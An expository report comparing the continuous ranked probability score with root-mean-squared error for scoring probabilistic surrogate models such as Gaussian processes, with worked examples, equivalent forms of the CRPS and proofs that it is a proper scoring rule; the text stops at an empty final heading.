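# The Continuous Ranked Probability Score and Root-Mean-Squared Error as Measures of Probabilistic Surrogate Models

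## Surrogate models and the two scores

A surrogate model, or emulator, is a fast statistical model that approximates a slow computer simulation. Researchers run the simulation at a limited number of input settings, fit the model to the results, and use it to predict the simulation's output at other settings. Many surrogates return a probability distribution for each prediction, which shows how far off the prediction might be. Root-mean-squared error (RMSE) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) are two common measures of how good such a model is. They can rank surrogates differently because RMSE depends only on the centre of each distribution, while the CRPS depends on the whole distribution.

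*Historical Perspective*, the opening chapter of Gramacy's textbook on surrogates, traces the term "surrogate" to physics, applied mathematics and engineering. Modellers in those fields solved equations numerically. As their models grew, each run took more computing, so they began to fit flexible statistical models to the runs they could complete. Sometimes they needed a substitute because they could no longer run the original simulation, for example when a software licence had expired or the supercomputer was full.

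The next chapter, *Four Motivating Datasets*, describes a reusable rocket booster that NASA proposed, which would glide back to Earth. Before building prototypes, NASA simulated the flow of air around the booster at re-entry. The simulation took three inputs (speed, angle of attack and side-slip angle) and returned six outputs, such as lift and drag. In the late 1990s a single run took between five and twenty hours. A grid with 100 values of each input would have needed a million runs, or about 570 years of computing at five hours each, one run after another. The researchers' first experiment had 3,167 runs. For a later experiment of 780 runs, they used a surrogate to help choose the inputs, putting more runs where its uncertainty was high. They then used the same surrogate to predict the outputs on a dense grid between those runs. If the surrogate's uncertainty had been badly wrong, they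 would have put the runs in the wrong places.

The standard surrogate is a Gaussian process, which another chapter of the book, *Gaussian Process Regression*, explains. Before seeing any runs, the modeller assumes that the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, with strong correlation between outputs at nearby inputs and almost none at distant ones. A covariance function sets how fast the correlation falls with distance. In the chapter's simplest case it is $\exp(-d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance between two inputs, so the correlation is 0.37 at distance 1 and about one in ten million at distance 4. After the runs, the standard formula for a conditional normal distribution gives a mean and a variance at every new input. The mean is a weighted sum of the outputs already seen. The variance shrinks from its original value, and it shrinks more when the runs are closer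 to the new input.

Suppose the model starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, and a single noise-free run returns the output 2. At the input of that run, the model now gives a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0. The mean and standard deviation are 1.56 and 0.63 at a distance of 0.5 from that input, 0.74 and 0.93 at a distance of 1, and 0.04 and 1.00 at a distance of 2, which is almost back to the starting values. The calculation is the same for a few hundred runs, but with a larger matrix, and the resulting error bars are narrowest at each run and widest between runs.

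Those standard deviations do not depend on the output, 2. They would have been the same if the run had returned 20, even though 20 would be a very surprising value for a model that started with a standard deviation of 1. The outputs affect the spread only through the choice of covariance function, whose parameters the modeller or the software usually picks to suit the data. Petit, Bect and colleagues (2021), in *Parameter selection in Gaussian process interpolation*, tested several criteria for picking these parameters and found that the family of covariance functions often mattered more than the criterion. A Gaussian process's standard deviation therefore depends on modelling assumptions, and it can be poor even where the mean is good.

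The spread can also represent two kinds of uncertainty. Many simulators, such as the solver for the rocket booster, are deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. For these, the spread represents the modeller's ignorance of what the function does between the runs. Running the simulator at one of those inputs would remove the uncertainty there. Other simulators are stochastic. In an agent-based model of an epidemic, virtual people meet and infect each other by chance, so two runs with identical inputs can end differently. More runs give a better estimate of the average outcome but don't reduce the scatter around it.

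A surrogate for a stochastic simulator has to allow for both ignorance and noise. If the two are independent, their variances add, so ignorance with a standard deviation of 0.3 and noise with one of 0.4 give a total standard deviation of 0.5. Gaussian process software handles the noise with an extra variance term, the "nugget", and some versions let the noise vary with the input. *All Emulators are Wrong, Many are Useful, and Some are More Useful* (Rumsey, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) compares 32 emulators on test functions, both without noise and with noise whose variance is a tenth of the function's, which makes the noise's standard deviation about 0.32 times the function's.

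### Predictive distributions, test sets and scoring rules

A surrogate model's predictive distribution is the distribution it gives for an unobserved output. One way to describe it is the cumulative distribution function $F(z)$, the probability that the output is at most $z$. For a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, $F(10)$ is 0.5, $F(12)$ is about 0.84 and $F(14)$ is about 0.98. Some surrogates have no simple formula for $F$ and instead return a finite set of samples, say 100 plausible outputs. In that case, $F(z)$ is the share of samples at or below $z$.

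Researchers compare the predictions with true outputs from a test set of simulator runs that were not used to fit the model. Scoring the model on its training runs would be useless, because a Gaussian process for a noise-free simulator passes through every one of them, so its errors there are all zero. For their 60 test functions, which are formulas that are quick to evaluate, Rumsey and colleagues computed 1,000 new test points. Their other 40 problems were fixed datasets, mostly from real simulations, where spare runs are scarce, so they used ten-fold cross-validation. This method splits the runs into ten parts, fits the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been the test set once.

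A scoring rule is a function that takes a predictive distribution and the true output and returns a numerical score. A model is usually summarized by its average score over the test set. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that two models' averages are directly comparable only if both are computed on exactly the same cases, because some cases are harder to predict than others.

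Papers differ on the sign of the CRPS. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their main definition of the CRPS has a minus sign and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most of the more recent literature treats scores as penalties. This report uses the penalty convention, so lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel also require a good scoring rule to be proper, meaning, roughly, that no distribution has a better expected score than the true one.

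### RMSE and the mean

Let $m_i$ be the mean of the predictive distribution for test run $i$, let $y_i$ be the true output, and let $n$ be the number of test runs. Then

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - y_i)^2}.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) leaves out the squaring and the root:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|m_i - y_i|.$$

Squaring leaves the average in squared units (square degrees, if the output is a temperature), and the root returns it to the units of the output. The root has to come after the averaging, because taking it first would undo the squaring for each run and give the MAE. Suppose four test runs have errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5. The squares average 7, so the RMSE is 2.65, while the MAE is 2. Four errors of 2 would give an MAE and an RMSE of 2. RMSE is therefore higher when the same total error is concentrated in a few large misses than when it is spread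 evenly. Taking the root does not change which of two models scores better on a given test set, since a larger average always has a larger root.

Squared error also settles which single number a model ought to return. Suppose an output $Y$ is uncertain and someone has to name one number $a$ in advance. The expected squared error is

$$E\big[(Y-a)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + \big(E[Y]-a\big)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on $a$, and the other term is zero when $a$ is the mean, so the mean minimises expected squared error. The median minimises expected absolute error. Raising $a$ slightly reduces its distance to outcomes above it and increases its distance to outcomes below it by the same amount, so the expected error stops falling once half the probability lies on each side.

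When an output is skewed, its mean and median can be far apart. For example, an epidemic simulator might produce no cases in three runs out of five and 10,000 cases in the other two, giving a mean of 4,000 and a median of 0. Predicting 0 gives a lower expected absolute error than predicting 4,000 (4,000 against 4,800). Predicting 4,000 gives the lower root-mean-squared error, about 4,900 against 6,300.

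Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) shows how badly a mismatched score can mislead. In a simulated market with a very volatile asset, a "statistician" who knew how the data arose forecast the true mean each day, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower mean absolute error (MAE), 0.96 against 0.97, but the statistician had the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. Gneiting recommends matching the score to the quantity the forecaster is asked to give. *Prediction scores*, part of the documentation for the Bayesian modelling R package inlabru, notes that applied work often ignores this and uses the predictive mean for both absolute and squared error. This makes no difference for a Gaussian process, because the mean and median of a normal distribution coincide. For a surrogate with skewed predictions, an MAE computed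 from the mean is hard to interpret.

### The CRPS

RMSE and MAE both reduce a predictive distribution to one number before they compare it with the truth. The CRPS keeps the whole function $F$:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2\,dz.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}$ is 0 when $z$ is below the true output $y$ and 1 otherwise. It is the cumulative distribution function of a perfect prediction, which puts all its probability on $y$. The CRPS is therefore the squared difference between the model's cumulative distribution function and this one, integrated over all $z$.

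The integral is easy to do by hand for a flat distribution. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly between 0 and 4, so that $F(z) = z/4$ in that range, and the true output is 1. Below 1 the gap is $z/4$, and its square integrates to 1/48. Above 1 the gap is $1 - z/4$, and its square integrates to 27/48. The score is 28/48, or about 0.58. A model that spread its probability evenly between 0 and 2 would score 1/6, or about 0.17, because its distribution is both narrower and centred on the right answer.

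The CRPS has the same units as the output, and Gneiting and Raftery show that it equals the absolute error for a model that returns a single number. Surrogates with and without uncertainty estimates can therefore be compared on one scale. A model's CRPS over a test set is the average of its scores, with no square root taken.

Matheson and Winkler (1976), in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, introduced the continuous ranked probability score to encourage people to report their own probabilities carefully. Their earlier report, *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions* (1973), explains the construction, which applies a squared penalty to the stated probability that the value falls below a threshold and integrates the penalty over all thresholds. Meteorologists later made it their most popular score for real-valued quantities, and Rumsey and colleagues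 use it as their main measure of emulators.

### Spread, calibration and sharpness

The ratio $k = s/\sigma$ compares a model's uncertainty with its errors, where $s$ is the standard deviation the model predicts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its actual errors. (Many papers write $\sigma$ for the model's own standard deviation, so formulas need care when copied between papers.) If the errors average zero, $\sigma$ equals the RMSE. A model is overconfident if $k$ is below 1 and underconfident if $k$ is above 1. With $k = 0.5$ and normal errors, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true outputs would contain only about 67%.

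Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often things actually happen, so a model with $k$ far from 1 is not calibrated. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, regardless of the true values. Gneiting and Raftery hold that forecasters should aim for the sharpest distributions they can get while staying calibrated. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. For example, a forecast of Seattle's top temperature on 4 July that repeats the historical distribution for that date is calibrated but gives little information about this year. The surrogate equivalent is a model that ignores its inputs and always returns the overall mean and variance of the training runs. Rumsey and colleagues include this model as a baseline in their comparison.

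In a Gaussian process, $s$ changes from input to input, so a single $k$ is a simplification. Petit and colleagues describe an old rule that serves the same purpose when $s$ varies. It divides each squared error by the model's predicted variance at that point and sets the overall variance so that these ratios average 1. Modellers who choose the other parameters by squared error need a rule like this because, in a noise-free Gaussian process, multiplying the overall variance by 100 makes every $s$ ten times larger but doesn't change the means or the RMSE.

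## What the CRPS measures that RMSE does not

Unlike RMSE, the CRPS depends on the spread and shape of a predictive distribution as well as its mean. It can be written in three equivalent forms. The threshold form adds up penalties over every possible cut-off for the output, and the quantile form averages penalties over every quantile of the distribution. The distance form takes the average distance between a random draw from the distribution and the observed output, then subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws.

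If a surrogate predicts a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and the true output is 11, the CRPS of that prediction is 0.66.

### The threshold form

The surrogate gives a probability of $F(12) = 0.84$ that the output is at most 12. The output was 11, so this event occurred and counts as 1. The Brier score for the threshold 12 is the squared difference, $(0.84 - 1)^2 = 0.025$. Brier introduced the score in 1950, as Waghmare and Ziegel recount, so that forecasters could not gain by giving probabilities they did not believe. At the threshold 10, the surrogate's probability is 0.5, but the output was above 10, so the event counts as 0 and the Brier score is 0.25.

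Let $\text{BS}_z(F,y)$ be the Brier score at the threshold $z$. It is the squared gap in the definition of the CRPS, so the CRPS is its integral over all thresholds:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\text{BS}_z(F,y)\,dz.$$

The CRPS can be approximated by adding up Brier scores at a few thresholds. With twelve thresholds, one unit apart from 4.5 to 15.5, the sum is 0.65, close to the exact 0.66. Thresholds below the true output of 11 contribute 0.58 of the 0.65. The largest penalty, 0.36, comes at 10.5, because the surrogate gave a probability of 0.60 to an output of at most 10.5 and the output was higher. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS* (2025), a memorandum by Ruparell, Hunt and colleagues from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, describes the same route from the Brier score to the CRPS. A sum over a fixed list of thresholds is the ranked probability score, which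 becomes the continuous version as the list grows to include every value.

A surrogate that gets the probability of exceeding 12 exactly right can have a good Brier score at that threshold and still be badly wrong about the probability of exceeding 8. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, point out that simple scores each evaluate one feature of the distribution, which for the Brier score is the probability at one threshold. The CRPS integrates the Brier score over all thresholds, so it evaluates the whole function $F$, which determines the distribution.

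The threshold form also lets an engineer who cares only about loads above a safety limit integrate over just the thresholds above that limit. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) studies weighted scores of this kind.

### The quantile form

The $\alpha$-quantile $q_\alpha$ of a predictive distribution is the value that the output should fall below with probability $\alpha$. For the example surrogate, the 10% quantile is 7.44, the 50% quantile (the median) is 10, and the 90% quantile is 12.56. The pinball loss, also called the quantile score, is a penalty for one such quantile:

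$$L_\alpha(q, y) = \begin{cases}\alpha\,(y - q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q - y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

Nine outputs in ten should fall below the 90% quantile and one in ten above it. The pinball loss therefore weights each unit of error nine times as heavily for an output above the quantile as for one below it. These weights offset the difference in frequency, so the expected loss is lowest when the predicted quantile is correct. At the median the weights are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error.

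The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 L_\alpha(q_\alpha, y)\,d\alpha.$$

When the true output is 11, the example surrogate's loss is 0.36 at the 10% level, 0.50 at the median and 0.16 at the 90% level. The average loss over the ten levels 5%, 15%, ..., 95% is 0.337, and twice that is 0.67, again close to the CRPS of 0.66.

This form shows how the CRPS penalizes overconfidence. Suppose another surrogate also has a mean of 10 but a standard deviation of only 0.5. Its 90% quantile is 10.64, which is below the output of 11, so the loss at that level is $0.9 \times 0.36 = 0.32$. The wider surrogate's loss at that level is half as large, although its 90% quantile is more than four times as far from the output.

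### Why the two forms agree

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) connects thresholds and quantiles through bets, which gives a short proof that the threshold and quantile forms of the CRPS are equal. In the bet, a ticket costs $1-\alpha$ and pays 1 if the output exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Someone who trusts the surrogate buys the ticket if the surrogate's probability of exceeding $\theta$ is larger than $1-\alpha$, which happens exactly when $q_\alpha$ is above $\theta$.

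The buyer's regret is the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. If the buyer takes the ticket and the output stays at or below $\theta$, the regret is the ticket's price, $1-\alpha$. If the buyer refuses the ticket and the output exceeds $\theta$, the regret is the missed profit, $\alpha$. Otherwise, the regret is zero.

We first add up the regret over all thresholds at a fixed price. Only thresholds between $q_\alpha$ and the true output $y$ contribute. The total, called the pinball loss, is the length of that interval times $\alpha$ if $y$ is above the quantile, or times $1-\alpha$ if it is below.

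We can instead fix the threshold $\theta$ and add up the regret over all prices $\alpha$. If the output exceeds $\theta$, the regret is $\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ from 0 to $F(\theta)$, which totals $F(\theta)^2/2$. Otherwise, the regret is $1-\alpha$ for every $\alpha$ from $F(\theta)$ to 1, which totals $(1-F(\theta))^2/2$. Each total is half the Brier score. The threshold form and the quantile form therefore add up the same regrets in a different order, and the CRPS is twice their sum.

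The bets also show why neither a very narrow nor a very wide distribution does well. Suppose a ticket costs 0.30 and pays 1 if the output exceeds 10.8. The surrogate with standard deviation 0.5 gives this a probability of 0.05, so its user refuses the ticket and misses a profit of 0.70. The surrogate with standard deviation 2 gives it 0.34, so its user buys the ticket and makes that profit. If a second ticket costs 0.10 and pays 1 when the output exceeds 12, the wider surrogate gives a probability of 0.16, so its user buys and loses 0.10. The user of the narrower surrogate refuses the ticket and avoids the loss.

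### The distance form

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the predictive distribution. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'|.$$

The first term is the average distance from a draw to the truth. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the distribution's spread. The formula applies to any distribution with a finite mean, and anyone who can sample from a surrogate can estimate both terms.

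The equality with the threshold form follows from a small piece of algebra. At each threshold $z$, let $g$ be the size of the gap between $F(z)$ and the 0-or-1 step, so that $g$ is $F(z)$ below the truth and $1-F(z)$ above it. In both cases

$$g^2 = g - g(1-g) = g - F(z)\big(1-F(z)\big).$$

The gap $g$ is the probability that $z$ lies between a random draw $X$ and the truth $y$, so its integral over $z$ is the expected distance between them, $E|X-y|$. Similarly, two independent draws $X$ and $X'$ fall on opposite sides of $z$ with probability $2F(z)(1-F(z))$, which integrates over $z$ to $E|X-X'|$. The second term is half of this.

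Although the CRPS subtracts the spread, a model can't get a very low score by making its distribution extremely wide, a concern raised in the ECMWF memorandum. Widening the distribution also moves the draws away from the truth, and the first term grows faster than the spread term. The distance between two draws is never more than the sum of their distances from the truth, so $E|X-X'|$ is at most $2E|X-y|$ and the CRPS can't be negative. For a normal distribution whose standard deviation $s$ is much larger than its error, the first term is about $0.80s$ and the second about $0.56s$, so the score is about $0.23s$ and keeps rising with $s$.

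Even a perfect surrogate has a positive CRPS on average, unless it has no uncertainty left. If the true output comes from the surrogate's distribution, it is just another draw, so its average distance from $X$ equals the average distance between $X$ and $X'$. The CRPS subtracts only half of that distance, and the other half remains as the average score. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives this value for the average CRPS of a forecast that is exactly right. The ECMWF memorandum mistakenly puts the distance from a draw to the truth, for a perfect forecast, at half the distance between two draws, which would make the average CRPS zero.

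### Squaring the distances removes the spread

Now replace both absolute values in the distance form by squares. Let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the predictive distribution. The average squared distance from a draw to the truth is $s^2 + (m-y)^2$. Two independent draws have the same mean, and their variances add, so the average squared distance between them is $2s^2$. Then

$$E\big[(X-y)^2\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}E\big[(X-X')^2\big] = s^2 + (m-y)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2s^2 = (m-y)^2.$$

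If the absolute differences in the CRPS formula are squared, the predictive variance cancels exactly and leaves the squared error of the mean, as Petit and colleagues note in their study of Gaussian processes. Averaging this error over the test set and taking the root gives RMSE. RMSE and the CRPS therefore come from the same formula, but RMSE does not depend on the predicted uncertainty. The cancellation also holds for non-normal distributions, since the calculation uses only the mean and the variance.

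Absolute distances don't cancel in the same way. Suppose the predictive distribution is normal and the truth is at its mean. Two draws are then on average $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart as a draw is from the mean. The second term is half the average distance between draws, so subtracting it removes 71% of the penalty for spread and leaves 29%. With squared distances the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt{2}$, so the second term removes the whole penalty.

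Gneiting and Raftery treat both scores as members of one family, the energy score, which raises distances to a power. A power of 1 gives the CRPS, and the limiting power of 2 gives squared error. In the normal case above, a power of 1.5 leaves 16% of the penalty for spread and a power of 1.9 leaves 3%, so the stated uncertainty gradually loses influence as the power approaches 2.

Leaving out the second term would not help, because the squared version would then be $(m-y)^2 + s^2$, which penalizes all of the spread. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a criterion of this form, which some Bayesian statisticians used to choose between models. A forecaster gets the best expected score under it by reporting the mean with no uncertainty, however uncertain they are. The CRPS penalizes only part of the spread, which is enough to discourage needless width without also discouraging honest error bars.

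### Five surrogates with the same RMSE

Suppose five surrogates all predict a mean of 10 and the true output is 11, so each has an RMSE of 1 on this one case. Their predictive distributions are normal with standard deviations of 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, where 0 means that the surrogate returns only the number 10.

The arithmetic for $s = 1$ goes as follows. The difference $X - y$ is normal with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1. The average absolute value of such a variable is

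$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-1/2} + \big(2\Phi(1) - 1\big) = 0.484 + 0.683 = 1.167,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The difference between two draws is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so its average absolute value is $2/\sqrt{\pi} = 1.128$, and half of that is 0.564. The CRPS is $1.167 - 0.564$, or 0.60. For normal distributions there is also a closed formula that gives the answer in one step. The table lists all five, with every column rounded.

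| Standard deviation $s$ | RMSE | Average distance to the truth | Half the distance between two draws | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.79 | 1.13 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.07 | 2.82 | 1.25 |

Raising the standard deviation from 0 to 0.5 hardly changes the average distance to the truth, because most of the draws are still below 11 and those that move closer to it offset those that move away. The spread term grows by 0.28, and the score improves by nearly that much. Raising the standard deviation from 2 to 5 adds 2.28 to the distance but only 1.69 to the spread term, so the score gets worse.

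The CRPS is lowest at a standard deviation of about 1.2, where it is just under 0.60, and it is quite flat near there. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 increases the CRPS by only 0.06, while lowering it from 1 to 0.5 increases the CRPS by 0.12. Above a standard deviation of about 3.8, the surrogate scores worse than one that returns only the number 10, so adding wide enough error bars to a prediction can make its CRPS worse.

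A single case can't show which standard deviation is right. An output of 11 is unremarkable for a surrogate with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 5, and it takes many cases to tell these apart. The example does show that RMSE can't distinguish between the five surrogates, because it uses only the predictive mean, which is the same for all of them.

### The CRPS is not the area between two curves

The CRPS integrates the squared gap between the model's cumulative distribution function and the step at the true output. A gap of 0.5 contributes 0.25 per unit of width, and a gap of 0.1 contributes only 0.01. The CRPS is often described as the area between the two curves, which omits the squaring. The ECMWF memorandum describes it this way in its text and in the caption of its diagram, although the formula printed beside them is correct.

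By the argument used for the distance form, the plain area is $E|X-y|$, the average distance to the truth, so the third column of the table also lists the areas. For the surrogate with a standard deviation of 2, the area is 1.79 and the CRPS is 0.66. More importantly, the area ranks the surrogates differently. It is smallest for the bare prediction of 10 and grows with the standard deviation, so a modeller who used it would always prefer the surrogate with no error bars.

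Ferson and colleagues made this mistake in engineering when they proposed the plain area between two cumulative distribution functions as a measure for validating simulation models. They wanted a measure that would reduce to the absolute error for two single numbers, respond to every aspect of a distribution, have physical units and be mathematically well behaved. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, found that the area meets the first three requirements but fails the fourth, and that the version that squares the difference between the functions meets all four.

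In their counterexample, the true output is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that returns exactly this distribution has an average area of 1/3. A model that always returns 0.5 with certainty has an average area of 1/4, so it scores better even though it is wrong about the uncertainty. With the gap squared, the correct model averages 1/6 and the overconfident one still averages 1/4, so the correct model scores better. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues also compared models with sets of observations instead of single ones. In their simulations, the unsquared area still favoured a distribution that was too concentrated, for every set size up to 25.

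### Point predictions and units

When a surrogate returns a single number $m$, the CRPS equals the absolute error $|m-y|$. Such a prediction is a distribution with all its probability at $m$. Two draws from it are always identical, so the second term of the distance form is zero and the first is $|m-y|$. The threshold form gives the same result, because the squared gap is 1 at every threshold between $m$ and $y$ and 0 elsewhere, so it integrates to $|m-y|$.

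The CRPS of a single-number prediction is its absolute error, so over a test set the CRPS of a surrogate that returns only single numbers is its MAE. A neural network of this kind can therefore be compared with a Gaussian process that returns distributions by comparing the network's MAE with the Gaussian process's CRPS. This tests whether the Gaussian process's distributions are more useful than the network's single numbers. A Gaussian process with bad enough error bars can score worse than the network even when its means are more accurate.

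The comparison makes sense only because the CRPS, like the MAE, is in the units of the output. Both terms of the distance form are distances, so changing the output from kilometres to metres multiplies the score by 1,000. A CRPS of 0.6 therefore can't be judged good or bad without knowing the scale of the output, and if a surrogate has outputs in different units, their scores can't simply be averaged.

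The epidemic simulator from the discussion of means and medians produced no cases in three of its five runs and 10,000 cases in the other two. Four surrogates could predict these runs in different ways. The first returns 0, the second returns the mean of 4,000, the third returns a normal distribution with the correct mean and standard deviation (about 4,900), and the fourth gives a probability of 0.6 to no cases and 0.4 to 10,000.

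| Prediction | RMSE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| The number 0 | 6,320 | 4,000 |
| The number 4,000 | 4,900 | 4,800 |
| Normal, mean 4,000, standard deviation 4,900 | 4,900 | 2,930 |
| 0 with probability 0.6, 10,000 with probability 0.4 | 4,900 | 2,400 |

The last three predictions have the same RMSE because they all have a mean of 4,000. The CRPS is worst for the single value of 4,000, because no run came near that value and the prediction includes no uncertainty. The normal distribution scores much better, but it puts a fifth of its probability on negative case counts and a good deal more on mid-sized outbreaks that never happen. The two-outcome distribution has the same mean and standard deviation as the normal distribution, so its CRPS is 530 cases lower only because of its shape.

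## Why the CRPS is a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule is proper if no predictive distribution has a better expected score than the true distribution of the output. It is strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score. The CRPS is strictly proper for outputs with a finite mean. Squared error is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the correct mean achieves the best expected score.

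Let $F$ be the distribution that a surrogate gives for an output $Y$, let $G$ be the distribution that $Y$ really follows, and let $S(F, y)$ be the score of $F$ when the output turns out to be $y$. The expected score is

$$S(F, G) = E_{Y \sim G}\big[S(F, Y)\big].$$

The rule is proper for a class of distributions if

$$S(G, G) \le S(F, G)$$

for every $F$ and $G$ in that class. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $F = G$.

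Some natural-looking penalties fail this test. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who states 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.4 when the event happens and 0.6 when it doesn't, which averages 0.48. A forecaster who states 1 receives a penalty of 0 when it happens and 1 when it doesn't, which averages 0.40. The exaggerated forecast has the lower average penalty, so the absolute difference is improper. With the squared difference (the Brier score), the averages are 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.40 for stating 1.

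Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the idea of a proper scoring rule to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Gneiting and Raftery trace the word "proper" to a 1968 paper by Winkler and Murphy. Gneiting and Raftery's 2007 paper in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* became the standard reference on the subject.

### The expected CRPS

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds, so the proof can start with one threshold $z$. Let $I$ be 1 if the output is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. Its average is $G(z)$, the true probability of that event. Since $I$ is only ever 0 or 1, $I^2 = I$, and the expected penalty at this threshold is

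$$E\big[(F(z) - I)^2\big] = F(z)^2 - 2F(z)G(z) + G(z) = \big(F(z) - G(z)\big)^2 + G(z)\big(1 - G(z)\big).$$

The last step adds and subtracts $G(z)^2$. Integrating over all thresholds gives

$$E_{Y \sim G}\big[\text{CRPS}(F, Y)\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z) - G(z)\big)^2dz + \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}G(z)\big(1 - G(z)\big)\,dz.$$

*Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) gives this derivation line by line. The second integral does not involve $F$, so the surrogate can't change it. The first integral is never negative, and it is zero when $F = G$, so the CRPS is proper. If $F$ and $G$ differ at any point, they differ over some interval to its right, because cumulative distribution functions are right-continuous. The first integral is then positive, so the CRPS is strictly proper.

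We can check the formula on the epidemic simulator that produces no cases with probability 0.6 and 10,000 cases with probability 0.4. Between 0 and 10,000 the true function $G$ is 0.6, so the second integral is $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 10{,}000 = 2{,}400$, which is the expected CRPS of the surrogate that gave exactly those probabilities. For the surrogate that always predicted 0, $F$ is 1 there, so the first integral adds $0.4^2 \times 10{,}000 = 1{,}600$, for a total of 4,000. For a surrogate that gave each outcome a probability of 0.5, the first integral would add $0.1^2 \times 10{,}000 = 100$. Getting the probability of an outbreak wrong by 0.1 therefore raises the expected CRPS by only about 4%, which could be hard to detect with a small test set.

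The first integral is the score divergence of the CRPS, the expected score of $F$ minus that of the true distribution. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (2016) points out that a scoring rule is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative. Waghmare and Ziegel add that the divergence of the CRPS is symmetric, so swapping $F$ and $G$ leaves it unchanged, and that its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. Many proper scoring rules have neither property.

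The proof of strictness needs the second integral to be finite. It equals half the average distance between two independent outputs, so it is finite when the output has a finite first moment, meaning that $E|Y|$ is finite. If the integral is infinite, every surrogate has the same infinite expected CRPS. This happens, for example, when the output is the ratio of two independent normal variables with mean zero, because large values are common enough to make $E|Y|$ infinite. Gneiting and Raftery therefore call the CRPS proper for all distributions on the real line and strictly proper for those with a finite first moment. Any output with fixed upper and lower limits meets this condition, such as the number of cases in a simulated epidemic, which lies between zero and the size of the simulated population.

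### The expected squared error

Let $\mu_F$ and $\mu_G$ be the means of $F$ and $G$. With $\mu_F$ as the prediction, the expected squared error is $(\mu_F - \mu_G)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G)$, the squared gap between the predicted and true means plus the variance of the output. This is lowest when the two means agree, so squared error is proper. It is not strictly proper, because the formula depends on $F$ only through its mean. Lindgren calls squared error a proper score "targeting the expectation", and absolute error a proper score targeting the median.

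*Towards new cross-validation-based estimators for Gaussian process regression* (2020) notes that squared error is not strictly proper even among normal distributions, since a normal distribution can have the right mean and any standard deviation. Squared error becomes strictly proper only if, as Waghmare and Ziegel observe, the candidate distributions all have the same shape and spread and differ just in location, so that the mean identifies the distribution.

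The guarantee applies to the mean squared error, not to its root. With a single test run, the RMSE is the absolute error, and the best prediction for that is the median. The difference shrinks as the test set grows, because the RMSE converges to the square root of the expected squared error.

Squared error and the CRPS both measure a squared distance between the forecast and the output. For squared error, the output is a number whose average is $\mu_G$. For the CRPS, the output is represented by a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $Y$, and the average of these step functions is $G$. The expected squared distance to a random object is smallest at the object's average, so expected squared error is smallest at $\mu_G$ and the expected CRPS is smallest at $G$. *Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2024) uses this geometry for a family of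 scores that represent each distribution as a point in a space of functions and measure half the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. *Strictly proper kernel scores and characteristic kernels on compact spaces* (Steinwart and Ziegel, 2017) proves that such a score is strictly proper exactly when no two distributions are represented by the same point. The CRPS meets this condition because it represents each distribution by its full cumulative distribution function, while squared error does not because it uses only the mean, which many distributions share.

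### Measures that a modeller can game

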